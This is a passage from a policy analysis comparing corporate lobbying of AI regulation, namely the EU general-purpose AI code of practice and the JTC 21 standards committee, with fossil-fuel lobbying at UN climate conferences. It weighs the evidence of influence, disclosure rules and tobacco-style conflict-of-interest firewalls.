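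Meta declined to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and cited unresolved legal problems in the code, according to PC Gamer's *A week after Meta turned it down, Google agrees to sign*. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, announced on 30 July that the company would sign. In a post quoted in Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*, Walker wrote that the final version came "closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals". Google still worried about copyright, slower approvals and exposure of trade secrets. Walker's statement suggests that the text had moved in Google's direction, but it does not identify which changes persuaded the company to sign.

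Not all the companies given special access became full signatories of the code. Corporate Europe Observatory names 11 of the companies invited to the provider workshops. Six of them were on the European Commission's list of full signatories in April 2026: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI. Meta, Apple, Hugging Face, SoftBank and the Finnish developer SiloAI were not. Meta therefore had a chance to influence the code before declining to follow it.

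Chatham House takes the signatures as evidence that companies complain about EU rules but mostly try to comply in the end. That may be true, but companies would also have signed if the drafters had removed the measures they disliked most. Signing also brings continued access through the Commission's Signatory Taskforce. Digital Watch's *EU advances AI copyright safeguards through GPAI taskforce discussions* describes the taskforce's second meeting, at which signatories compared ways to reduce copyright problems in their models' output.

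### Lobbying through governments

Besides the chairs, companies could lobby the member states, which had a say through the AI Board. Google's entry in the German register lists six documents about the code, totalling 130 pages, that it sent to three federal ministries and members of the Bundestag between October 2024 and February 2025. One was 102 pages long and reached the economics ministry on 15 January, the day comments on the second draft were due. BusinessEurope, a federation of business associations, lobbied the Swedish government and called copyright the "make or break" chapter.

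The US government also supported the companies. Its Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving it in late April 2025. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, which cites Bloomberg, the letter called the code excessively burdensome and pressed for a pause in implementing the AI Act. The Trump administration had threatened tariffs in February against governments that taxed or fined US technology companies, so the Commission had reason to take the letter seriously.

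The letter probably does not explain the concessions in the third draft, because Bloomberg reported on it more than a month after that draft came out. It could have affected the final version, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The Commission published the code without pausing the Act's rules on general-purpose AI, which began to apply that August.

Political pressure for lighter rules came from the United States, but there was also a good deal of opposition within Europe. The chief executives of leading European companies asked in early July for a two-year delay to the code and the Act, according to Chatham House.

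### The consultants

The AI Office hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to support the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that all three had ties to companies the code would cover.

Wavestone announced in 2023 that Microsoft had chosen it to help French companies adopt Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. It received a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, when it was already working for the AI Office. Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Corporate members pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year and can contribute ideas about CEPS's research priorities.

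How serious these ties are depends on what the consultants did. People who dealt with them said they organised meetings, managed communications and collected questions, which is mostly administrative work with little room for bias. But sources also said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for use in the drafting. Someone who condenses hundreds of submissions can easily give some more prominence than others, even unintentionally, though nobody has shown that this happened.

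EU financial rules require the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect its ability to do the job impartially. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told the campaigners that the ties were not illegal or automatically a conflict of interest, but could still be a problem from a democratic point of view. He asked whether the consultants had declared them and whether the Commission had checked. The Commission did not reply to the campaigners before publication, and Wavestone cited its customers' privacy when asked about its tasks. By contrast, the Commission decided not to use Ernst & Young as an assessor for the AI standards.

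The two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in May 2025. They argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI and that the Commission should therefore have rejected both firms, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. In February 2026 she opened an inquiry into the code's exemptions from the Act's rules on energy data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026), but that case began with a separate complaint from a member of the European Parliament.

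## How access becomes influence, and how far this has been shown

AI companies asked the drafters of the EU code of practice to delete a measure on third-party data, and the final code does not include it. Few other cases in either industry come as close to showing influence, because companies mostly use their access in private. They can use it in at least five ways, and most of these work better for an AI developer than for an oil company at a COP.

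### Five channels

A company can supply technical information that officials lack. Governments at a COP depend little on oil companies for climate science, which public institutions largely produce, but oil exporters have had some success in promoting remedies. *How a Secret Vote by U.N. Scientists Legitimized Carbon Capture* (Worth, Westervelt and Stone, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia and other exporting countries pressed the UN for a report on carbon capture (catching carbon dioxide from industry or the air and burying it). The UN scientists had so little evidence that their assessment of the storage's safety was an informed guess. Many governments and companies now base their net-zero pledges on that report. The pressure in this account came from states, though oil companies also stood to gain.

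An AI developer has a bigger advantage because it holds most of the data on its own models and decides what to release. One expert told Wei and colleagues that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, at a time when other companies normally published such details.

Proposing wording works best in a standards committee, where a company's employee can write it into the draft. An oil company at a COP has to find a government to propose its wording, and AI companies could only comment on the code of practice.

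Companies can also set the agenda by steering discussion towards some problems and remedies and away from others. The Center for International Environmental Law, a campaign group, counted about 700 carbon capture lobbyists at COP31, up from 531 in Belém the year before. *Oil states push hard for unproven fix at doomed UN climate talks* (Raw Story, 2026), a reprint of a ProPublica article, reports that 45 of the 700 had access to closed negotiating sessions. The number of carbon capture lobbyists rose by about a third while total conference registrations rose by about two-thirds, so their share of attendees probably fell. The group has not counted lobbyists for other technologies, so it is hard to say whether 700 is a lot.

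AI developers often set the agenda by publishing safety rules before any law exists. Wei and colleagues mention Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. Experts worried that such announcements become the starting point for regulation. Wei and colleagues point out that this isn't always harmful, and a rule based on working practice may be better than one that officials invent. But when a regulation is modelled on a company's own policy, that company has little reason to seek changes to it.

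Companies gain little influence at a COP by offering or withholding cooperation, because governments can adopt a decision without any company's agreement. An oil company can threaten to cancel an investment, but it would normally make that threat to a national government outside the conference. AI developers can refuse to sign a code or to open a model for testing. Birhane and colleagues add that some AI companies have withheld digital services from a jurisdiction to put pressure on its regulators. Such pressure is difficult to tell from ordinary business, since a company may keep a product out of a country because the law there makes it expensive to offer. Two of the researchers also disagreed over whether to label a partnership between the French developer Mistral and Helsing, a German defence start-up, as economic coercion of a government. The team then restricted the label to explicit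 threats and dropped it in this case.

Only states make decisions at a COP, so the most useful channel for industry there is a friendly government. AI companies have also worked through governments. Two experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister known as a critic of the technology industry. O later co-founded Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. The US government also took the companies' side in its letter against the code of practice, though nobody has shown that the letter changed the text.

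### What experts on AI policy reported

The best-known study of which channels matter in AI policy is by Wei and colleagues, who held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and campaign groups. Four interviews were with Europeans. The researchers did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

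Interviewees saw a list of channels and were asked which were most relevant. The table gives the number of interviews in which experts named each channel as important. It includes only the channels for which the paper's text gives a figure.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | An example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would cost the US an AI race with China |
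| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be seen with technology executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | An investment firm's promise to fund candidates who oppose regulation |
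| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Possibly delaying the work of standards bodies |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending large numbers of comments to a US agency |

These figures measure how many experts considered a channel important, not how much it changes policy. A channel that works best in secret would probably score low. The sample was small and not random, and the researchers warn against applying the results outside the United States. The warning matters for the low score on procedural obstruction, because the one expert who mentioned it worked at a European think tank, and people inside JTC 21 later voiced the same suspicion.

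The study was also done early, before the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI, so the experts were partly predicting how companies would try to weaken such rules. In 2026, Birhane and colleagues instead classified 100 news articles, 25 from their own collection and 75 from Reuters coverage around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits and the final negotiations on the AI Act. They found 249 instances of 27 mechanisms. Efforts to shape public debate came up most often, followed by companies ignoring existing laws or interpreting them in contentious ways, which the earlier study had barely considered.

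The later study has a larger sample but is not clearly more reliable. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters articles, so the results depend heavily on the choice of articles. Two people classified each article. Before discussing their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Settling differences by discussion is normal, but this much initial disagreement suggests that the categories leave a lot to judgement. The study is useful as a catalogue of tactics, but Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

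Tran and colleagues found that businesses supplied less evidence in public comments than other commenters did, which gives some support to the experts' low ranking of information overload.

### Industry-funded research

Companies can also influence policy through the research that officials read. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can happen without anyone behaving dishonestly. A company funds scientists whose approach already suits it. Those scientists then publish more, get better jobs and train more students, and the field gradually shifts. The evidence from older industries is fairly good. For example, scientists with tobacco funding were less likely than others to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer.

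The paper's most detailed technology example concerns statistical thresholds at Meta. A study of the 2020 US election, on which Meta collaborated, found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this large if leaving had no effect, was 0.015. It rose to 0.076 after a correction for testing many outcomes, and the effect was treated as not significant. But Meta's own researchers had accepted any p-value below 0.1 when they looked for benefits to well-being. The correction itself was good practice. The problem is that evidence of harm had to meet a stricter standard than evidence of benefit. Most of the paper's examples come from social media, and it is less certain how common such choices are in research on AI models.

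Oil companies have also withheld research. Exxon's scientists accurately predicted global warming in the late 1970s, and the company did not disclose their predictions. This delayed action, but independent scientists could eventually reach the same conclusions from their own measurements. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that the problem is worse with technology companies, because they control the data that outsiders would need.

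More recently, the investigative newsrooms ProPublica and Drilled alleged that BP executives had helped shape a widely cited 2004 Princeton paper that helped to popularise carbon capture. The researchers deny this, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Princeton researchers deny allegations that 2004 climate paper was ‘significantly shaped’* (2026).

Academic research on AI has close ties to industry, partly because universities can't afford the computing power needed to study large models. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues about asking a small circle of researchers at a conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large share had. This is only an anecdote, and the affiliation evidently hadn't stopped them from being critical. For industry funding of research to change a rule, it would also have to affect the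 findings, and the findings would then have to affect officials.

### What would count as proof

Showing that a company influenced a text requires a request from the company that predates the change, a close match between the two, and good reasons to reject other explanations. If the request is undated, the company may have endorsed what the drafters already planned. Without a close match, almost any weakening of a text would count as a success for industry. Ruling out other explanations is usually the hardest part, because many people want the same change and drafters seldom say whom they listened to. It would help if only one company had asked for the change, or if a drafter confirmed the reason for it. Meeting all three requirements would prove influence, but proving capture would also require evidence that the public lost out.

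The strongest climate case is probably Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, which lets countries trade emission cuts. David Hone, Shell's chief climate change adviser, told an audience at the 2018 conference in Katowice that the International Emissions Trading Association (IETA) could take some credit for the article's existence. He said that many elements of a proposal IETA had drawn up beforehand appear in the agreement. But a lobbyist has reason to exaggerate in front of members who pay for the lobbying. Governments had also been trading emission cuts under the Kyoto Protocol for years, and several wanted to continue, so Article 6 could easily have existed without IETA, though IETA may well have influenced the wording.

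The argument over carbon capture at COP31 is more recent and the evidence is weaker. UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), dated 16 November, is an early version of the cover decision, a COP's main political statement, and came out of consultations run by the presidency. According to Raw Story, a draft from that day encouraged a transition away from fossil fuels and recommended enough carbon capture to remove at least 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2035. Three days later, the text no longer included the transition but kept the carbon capture target. The final draft, on 22 November, still included carbon capture but made the target less specific. An environmental advocate quoted by Worth (2026), in *At a Doomed U.N. Conference, Saudi Arabia and Other Oil States Pushed*, said the result "really had the fossil fuel industry's fingerprints all over it".

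The drafts fit what the industry wants, but nobody has published a company's request for these particular edits. Saudi Arabia and its allies openly demanded the same thing, and because the conference decides by consensus, their objection was enough to keep the fossil-fuel wording out. The conference did not adopt the text anyway.

The strongest AI case is the code of practice's measure on third-party data, which the drafters narrowed and then dropped after the companies asked in a joint paper for its deletion. The timing and the outcome both fit influence by the companies, but the chairs may have decided for themselves that the measure was unworkable or went beyond the AI Act. They published no drafts in the last four months that might show when they changed their minds. They also rejected several other requests in the same paper, so they were not simply accepting everything the companies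 wanted.

The evidence of influence is therefore somewhat stronger in the AI case than in either climate case, but this doesn't mean that AI companies have more influence, because more of the AI documents are public. The chairs published three drafts and Germany's lobbying register published the companies' paper, while nobody publishes what oil companies send to the Saudi energy ministry.

### Whether more delegates mean weaker texts

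Campaigners often argue that a high number of fossil-fuel lobbyists threatens the outcome of a COP. If attendance had a strong effect, one might expect the conferences with the most lobbyists to produce the weakest wording on fossil fuels. The table lists the lobbyist counts from Kick Big Polluters Out (KBPO) alongside the wording from each conference.

| Conference | Fossil-fuel lobbyists | Wording on fossil fuels |
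|---|---|---|
| COP26, 2021 | 503 | Phase down coal power that lacks carbon capture; phase out "inefficient" fossil-fuel subsidies |
| COP27, 2022 | 636 | Repeats the wording of COP26 |
| COP28, 2023 | 2,456 | First call to transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems |
| COP29, 2024 | 1,773 | No explicit repeat of the COP28 call |
| COP30, 2025 | 1,602 | No direct mention in the main decision |
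| COP31, 2026 | No comparable count | No cover decision |

COP28 in Dubai contradicts the simple claim that more lobbyists lead to weaker decisions. It had by far the most lobbyists, but the European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) confirms that its cover decision was the first to include a transition away from fossil fuels. The two conferences with the fewest lobbyists addressed only coal and subsidies.

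Concluding that lobbyists do no harm would be equally wrong. Only five of the six conferences have comparable counts, and better disclosure accounts for part of the COP28 figure. Even if attendance and wording were unrelated, the conference with the strongest text would have the highest of the five counts one time in five.

Causation could also run the other way. Global Witness noted at the time that the phase-out of fossil fuels was a focal point in Dubai, which gave the industry more reason to come. COP28 also concluded the first global stocktake, the progress review that the Paris Agreement requires every five years, so governments were under unusual pressure to address the causes of warming in the text. Both would increase industry attendance and strengthen the text, even if attendance and the text had no effect on each other.

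The table also does not show what governments would have agreed without the lobbyists. Many countries in Dubai wanted a "phase-out" of fossil fuels and got a "transition away". The decision also accepts a role for "transitional fuels", which most people take to mean gas. Lobbyists could have helped weaken the text even though it was the strongest so far. Comparing yearly totals cannot show whether they did, and data from a few more conferences would not help much. Researchers would learn more by following individual sentences through the drafts to find out which governments asked for each change and who had spoken to those governments.

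### Rival explanations

Producer states can block a climate text without help from companies. According to the European Parliament, Russia and a group of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia refused any wording on fossil fuels in the Antalya cover decision. More than 130 parties then refused to adopt a decision without such wording. Carbon Brief also reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the proposed pact in the final hours. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition. They report that many developing countries were willing to accept the pact despite its weaknesses.

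These accounts differ on who was at fault, but they all explain the collapse by what governments did. The organisers of an alternative summit in Antalya mostly did the same. The Turkish news site Bianet (2026) ran their statement under a headline about lobbyists' interests, but in it they blamed "deliberate political choices" that put states' political and economic interests first.

This explains the blocked wording well, and probably accounts for more of it than the lobbyists do. Its meaning is less clear for a state like Saudi Arabia, which owns most of its national oil company and gets much of its budget from oil. Asking whether the company influenced the government makes little sense if the two have nearly the same interests. AI has no close parallel so far, since no government depends on an AI developer for revenue to that extent.

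Lobbying in capitals may also matter more than attendance. Governments arrive at a COP with positions they have agreed at home, so a company that has already persuaded its own ministry has less need to send anyone. This would help to explain why changes in industry attendance do not match changes in the agreed texts. Figures on AI also support this view. Wei and colleagues cite research showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023 and that industry had hired 85% of them. They also cite a count in which industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held that year. Meetings are evidence of access rather than influence, but these contacts continue all year, while a summit lasts a few days.

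The explanation most favourable to AI companies is that drafters listen to them because the companies know things nobody else does. Dickinson, who is wary of regulation, notes that agencies without enough expertise have to turn to the regulated industry for guidance. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists tasks that only an advanced model's developer could take primary responsibility for, such as making it robust against attacks and monitoring how people use it. If a regulator changes a testing rule because a developer shows that the test doesn't work, the developer has influenced the rule and the public may be better off.

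Useful advice and self-interest often come together. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They mixed helpful information with points that suited the company. Policymakers who need such advice because they lack expertise will also find it hard to tell the two apart.

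Developers' expertise explains some changes better than others. It is a good reason to listen to them about how to evaluate a model, but a weaker reason to drop the copyright checks from the code of practice. Developers know more than outsiders about how they gather their datasets, but rightsholders and copyright lawyers know at least as much about whether anyone had permission to use the works in those datasets.

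## Disclosure rules

Since 2023 the UN climate secretariat has asked everyone who registers for a COP who they work for and how they are connected to the body that nominated them. Participants can decline to answer, and the public list then records the refusal, although a campaigner at Corporate Accountability called the disclosure "mandatory" in Inside Climate News' *UN Adds New Disclosure Requirements For Upcoming COP28*.

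### What the form asks

The nominator, which for a government is the national focal point who deals with the secretariat, enters each participant's details. UNFCCC's *Parties and Observer States User Manual* (2023) lists required fields such as name, nationality and badge type. The focal point must also enter a date of birth and an identity document number before confirming a delegate. Four fields carry a note that participants may withhold the information: relationship to the nominator, job title, department and home organisation. According to The Journal, the question about the relationship covers whether it is paid.

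From COP28 onwards, the 2023 rule also required the list of participants to name people with overflow badges, host-country guests, journalists and holders of temporary passes, in addition to the core delegations.

Civil society groups quoted in CTV News' *UN requires delegates at climate talks to reveal affiliation* welcomed the rule but said participants should also disclose who was funding their attendance. The secretariat added a question about funding two years later, for COP30. UNFCCC's *Changes to the registration system and process* sets out the additions, which apply only to observers and a small group attending under the UN's "global climate action" programme.

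| Question | Who gets it | Since | Can they decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship to the nominator | Government delegates and observers | COP28 | Yes, publicly |
| Job title, department, home organisation | Government delegates and observers | COP28 | Yes, publicly |
| Type of home organisation | Observers and climate action participants | COP30 | Yes, publicly |
| Immediate source of funding, and its type | Observers and climate action participants | COP30 | Yes, publicly |
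| Declaration that their participation fits the aims of the climate treaties | Observers and climate action participants | COP30 | Yes, publicly |

Press reports made the new questions sound stricter than they are. The Independent wrote that participants had to disclose their funding, but the UNFCCC calls the funding question optional. The declaration is probably the least useful addition, because an oil company that promotes carbon capture could sign it sincerely.

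The larger problem is that the new questions do not apply to people with government badges. Transparency International welcomed the changes but pointed out that state delegates often conceal their affiliations. Nearly 70% of the lobbyists whom Kick Big Polluters Out (KBPO) counted at COP29 held government badges, according to Transparency International, so the funding question would have missed them. The question covered a somewhat larger share in Antalya, where 203 of the 501 people in KBPO's new count came with non-governmental organisations.

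In its *Notification to Parties and Observer States* (2026), the UNFCCC promised to publish the affiliations and relationships of COP31 delegates on every type of government and observer badge. It also barred anyone from registering in two categories at once. The ban closes a small gap, because the Belém list showed people with several nominations only under the last badge they had used.

### Who checks the answers

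The secretariat checks participants' identities much more carefully than their employment. Participants must show a passport or national identity card to collect a badge, according to UNFCCC's *Information for COP 31 participants (A-Z)*. They do not have to show an employment contract. UNFCCC's *List of participants* (2025) explains that focal points and other nominators entered the data for Belém directly into the system, and the secretariat relied on them for any corrections.

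Draft conclusions from the June 2026 talks in Bonn, UNFCCC's *Arrangements for intergovernmental meetings* (2026), asked governments to "carefully review and verify" their delegations' registrations, including overflow badges. But the request concerned whether delegates were legally qualified to attend, and it did not mention employers. A government that has chosen to bring an oil executive also has little reason to press that person to disclose more.

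Under the COP31 notification, the penalty for lending someone a badge is suspension and a possible ban from future conferences. The notification sets no penalty for naming the wrong employer, though the secretariat could perhaps treat a lie about an employer as a breach of the code of conduct, which requires participants to act with integrity. Governments can add their own terms. The New Zealand Government, for example, told applicants for overflow badges at COP31 that it would remove the badge of anyone who broke its conditions.

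### What the rule has produced

The rule made it easier to count fossil fuel lobbyists. Campaigners worked through a provisional list of about 84,000 people at COP28, and Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society coalition denounces record breaking number of fossil fuel lobbyists* describes their analysis as the most in-depth study of the industry's presence at any climate talks up to then. An opinion piece, Climate Home News' *Here's how we take back control of COP*, credits the published list with increasing public scrutiny.

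The longer participant list probably mattered as much as the new disclosure questions. Of the 1,773 lobbyists at COP29, 339 were registered as state negotiators. If nearly 70% of the total came with governments, about 900 others, or half of all the lobbyists, had overflow badges. The lists before COP28 would not have named them.

Job titles have also been informative. Transparency International's analysis of COP31, reported by Gulati, found that about 70% of the 780 business delegates registered by EU member states held senior positions, and nearly all had overflow badges. According to the secretariat's 2023 manual, these badges are for people who do not attend the negotiations, such as security officers, communications staff, drivers and interpreters.

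Many participants still leave the question about their relationship unanswered, or answer it vaguely.

| Conference | Who is covered | Declined to answer | Declined or gave a vague answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| COP29 | All participants | 15% | 50%, counting "guest" and "other" |
| COP30 | National delegations | No separate figure | 54%, counting "guest" and "other" |
| COP31 | National delegations | 19% | 42%, counting "guest" |

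The 50% comes from an opinion piece published by Changemakr, and the other figures come from Transparency International. They do not show a trend. The COP29 figures include observers, and the 42% for COP31 leaves out people who chose "other", so it could easily understate the problem compared with the year before.

Whether "guest" should count as a refusal is debatable. An executive invited by a ministry can truthfully give that answer, and the home organisation appears in a separate field. If the list shows that a guest of Norway works for Equinor, the public knows most of what it needs to know. The 42% therefore includes people who may have concealed little, and it does not measure how many concealed their employer. KBPO's count depends mainly on the employer.

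Ministries, rather than individual delegates, probably left some of the affiliation fields blank. Transparency International found that Russia, Tanzania, South Africa and Mexico disclosed no affiliation for any of their delegates on full delegation badges at COP30. It is more likely that a focal point skipped the field for the whole delegation than that every delegate separately declined to answer. The secretariat could fix this by refusing forms that leave the field blank.

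### Whether attendance fell

The number of fossil-fuel lobbyists jumped in the first year of the rule, partly because of better disclosure, then fell by 35%, from 2,456 at COP28 to 1,602 at COP30. This drop is weak evidence that the rule deterred lobbyists, because the conferences shrank faster. Government and observer badges together fell by 55% over the same period, from 61,841 to 27,578, according to figures in the UNFCCC secretariat's *Arrangements for intergovernmental meetings* (March 2026). The comparison is rough because KBPO counts people who registered, while the secretariat's Belém figures count badges issued.

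The comparison can't extend to COP31 because KBPO changed its method. The best evidence for a deterrent effect comes from Europe. Sabido (2026), in *EU brings fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure*, credits campaigning for a drop in the number of lobbyists who came with EU governments, though France and Belgium kept bringing them. Campaigners could hardly have applied that pressure without a public list. But they are judging their own campaign, and by another count Italy's fossil-fuel contingent grew. If disclosure affects attendance, it probably does so through governments that fear bad publicity at home. There is little sign that the companies themselves are embarrassed.

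### What AI forums disclose

The EU publishes less than the UNFCCC about who attends meetings but more about who meets officials. Organisations that lobby the European Parliament, the Council or the Commission are expected to join the Transparency Register, which is based on a 2021 agreement between the three institutions. They declare what they spend on lobbying and which laws they are trying to influence, and consultancies must name the clients they lobby for. The register's secretariat can investigate an entry and remove an organisation from the register, a penalty that the COP form does not carry.

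European Commissioners and their closest advisers have published their meetings with lobbyists since the end of 2014. A Commission decision of December 2024 extended this requirement to all the Commission's managers, who may generally meet only registered organisations. The public can therefore find out that an AI company met a head of unit in the AI Office, and what the meeting was about.

COPs have no equivalent. The participant list shows that an oil executive was in Antalya but not whom the executive talked to. In *Why COP31 must break free from fossil fuel influence*, Suba (2026), who works for Transparency International, asked the COP31 presidency to release summaries of its meetings with outsiders and full lists of its team and funding sources. The proposal would have brought the presidency close to what the Commission already does.

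The EU rules have gaps where AI companies can most directly affect a text. JTC 21 belongs to two private standards bodies, so engineers who draft standards there are not meeting Commission managers, and their meetings go unreported. The chairs of the code of practice were outside experts, so the duty to publish meetings did not obviously cover their workshops with providers. The register also relies on what organisations declare about themselves.

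Disclosure at the AI summits depends on the host. The British lists for Bletchley Park and Seoul named organisations but not people. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance published the written submissions it received, so anyone can read what each submitter asked for.

### A consultant joins JTC 21

Suppose a self-employed consultant in Germany advises an AI developer, a hospital and an insurer on the AI Act. The German standards body, DIN, appoints the consultant to JTC 21, where they help draft a standard that the developer will later rely on.

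The public currently learns only what the consultant chooses to reveal. According to the European Commission, the online platform shows even committee members only that DIN made the appointment, and the confidentiality rules discourage other members from saying more.

The climate form would publicly list the consultant, with DIN as the nominator and the consultant's own firm as the home organisation. It wouldn't reveal the developer, because it covers employers and nominators but not clients. The funding question added for COP30 comes closer but covers only the immediate source. If the consultant paid for their own train tickets out of the developer's fees, they would truthfully name their own firm.

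Corporate Europe Observatory, which complained to the European Ombudsman about JTC 21, wants the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and to ensure that consultants "disclose the clients they are representing".

| What the public learns | Today | Climate form, with the COP30 questions | The complainant's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the consultant | Nothing | DIN | Not specified |
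| Employer | Nothing | The consultant's own firm | The consultant's own firm |
| Who pays for the committee work | Nothing | The immediate source, unless the consultant declines | Any client the consultant represents |
| The AI developer's name | Nothing | Only if it pays directly | Yes, if the consultant represents it |

Only the complainant's proposal is designed to reveal the developer, and whether it does depends on how "representing" is interpreted. The consultant could say that they advise the developer on compliance but speak only for themselves in JTC 21. Even if that were true, the consultant would have a reason not to upset a paying client. A better rule would cover any client with a commercial interest in the standard, whether or not the client had asked for anything.

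The climate form would show how many of the committee's experts work for corporations, but it would not resolve most of the dispute over who dominates the committee. The campaigners and the Commission disagree mostly about how to class the consultants, and the form would list nearly all of them under their own firms.

### Whether disclosure changes behaviour

Experiments suggest that disclosing an interest can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar they saw only from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had a closer look. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high, and in some cases the estimators were told this. Advisers inflated their suggestions more when their interest was disclosed. The estimators who were told discounted the advice, but by too little, and ended up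 worse off than if they had not known about the interest.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, or they may feel that a fair warning entitles them to be biased, which is usually called moral licensing. An expert from an AI company who has declared their employer might feel free to argue the company's case without restraint.

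Disclosure can also put pressure on the people receiving the advice. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow the advice because refusing would imply that they thought the adviser corrupt. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from a third party or when people could decide in private. This favours a published list over a round of declarations at the start of a meeting.

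Sah and Loewenstein reported in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest tended to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. A consultant can avoid a conflict by turning down a client or a seat on JTC 21, but a Microsoft engineer on the committee cannot avoid having Microsoft as an employer. If the result carries over, requiring consultants to name their clients should change their behaviour more than requiring employees to name their employers would change theirs.

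The coin experiment's result may not apply well to JTC 21. The estimators had one adviser and no way to check the advice, while an expert in JTC 21 faces other experts who know the subject and may work for a competitor. They can test a proposal on its merits, and knowing who benefits helps them decide what to check. The experiments are a good reason not to expect disclosure to make anyone impartial, but a weak reason to keep affiliations secret, because outsiders who want to study the committee need the information whatever its effect on the members.

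Disclosure of industry funding is also patchy in technology research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the norms there as lenient, so an expert may cite a study in a committee without anyone mentioning its sponsor.

### Privacy, secrecy and deterred experts

Publishing names exposes individuals, some of them junior, to criticism for their employer's positions. That concern is fair, but it doesn't apply to naming organisations. JTC 21 could publish how many experts each company has in each working group without naming them. KBPO already names only organisations in its reports on COPs, and its figures are little worse for it. Small firms are the exception, since naming a one-person consultancy identifies the person.

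Commercial secrecy is a stronger objection to naming clients than to naming employers. A developer may not want competitors to know that it has hired someone to prepare a product for the European market. But consultancies that lobby the Commission already have to name their clients in the Transparency Register, and the consultant in the example would have to name the developer if they lobbied an official on its behalf about the same standard. It is hard to see why writing the standard should require less openness than lobbying about it. If a client has a serious reason for secrecy, the consultant could give the type of company instead of its name. The Commission's argument about commercial harm concerned drafts and minutes, which are closer than a list of employers to what the standards bodies sell.

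The risk of losing experts deserves more weight than it might seem to, because a handful of people may do most of the drafting. COPs offer little guidance on this risk. Oil companies kept attending after the 2023 disclosure rules, but most companies value two weeks among ministers more than years of committee work, so they would give up the committee work more easily.

A disclosure rule could also drive away independent consultants. If an employee of a large company objects to being listed, the company can send someone else, but a consultant who would lose a client by naming it may leave, and the committee would then depend more on corporate staff. The standards bodies could reduce this risk by starting with the names of experts' employers, which are a small burden to disclose, and by at first asking only those who edit a standard or lead a working group to name their clients.

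## Firewalls and conflict-of-interest rules

Disclosure rules let the public find out that an oil executive is attending a COP, but they don't exclude the executive. A firewall would keep the executive out of at least some of the meetings. Campaigners who want one for the climate talks usually cite the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty that entered into force in 2005.

### The tobacco rule

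Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control requires governments, when setting and carrying out tobacco policies, to protect them from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests" in ways that fit their own laws. According to *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?*, an assessment of how countries have applied the article, it was the first provision of its kind in an international treaty.

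The article is binding but vague. Most of the detail is in WHO's *Guidelines for implementation* (2013), which the member governments adopted unanimously in November 2008 and which they are only "encouraged" to follow. The guidelines start from the principle that there is a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health, because tobacco is addictive and kills people. Several recommendations follow from it:

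- Officials should meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and in public whenever possible.
- Governments should refuse draft laws written by the industry or with its help. They should also refuse voluntary codes drafted by the industry as a substitute for enforceable rules.
- Nobody who works for the industry should sit on a body that sets tobacco or health policy, or on a delegation to the treaty's own conferences.
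- Governments should not hire contractors whose interests conflict with tobacco control.
- Officials who plan to take a tobacco job within a set period after leaving should inform their institution.

The last of these is weaker than it may look, since an official who gives notice can still take the job.

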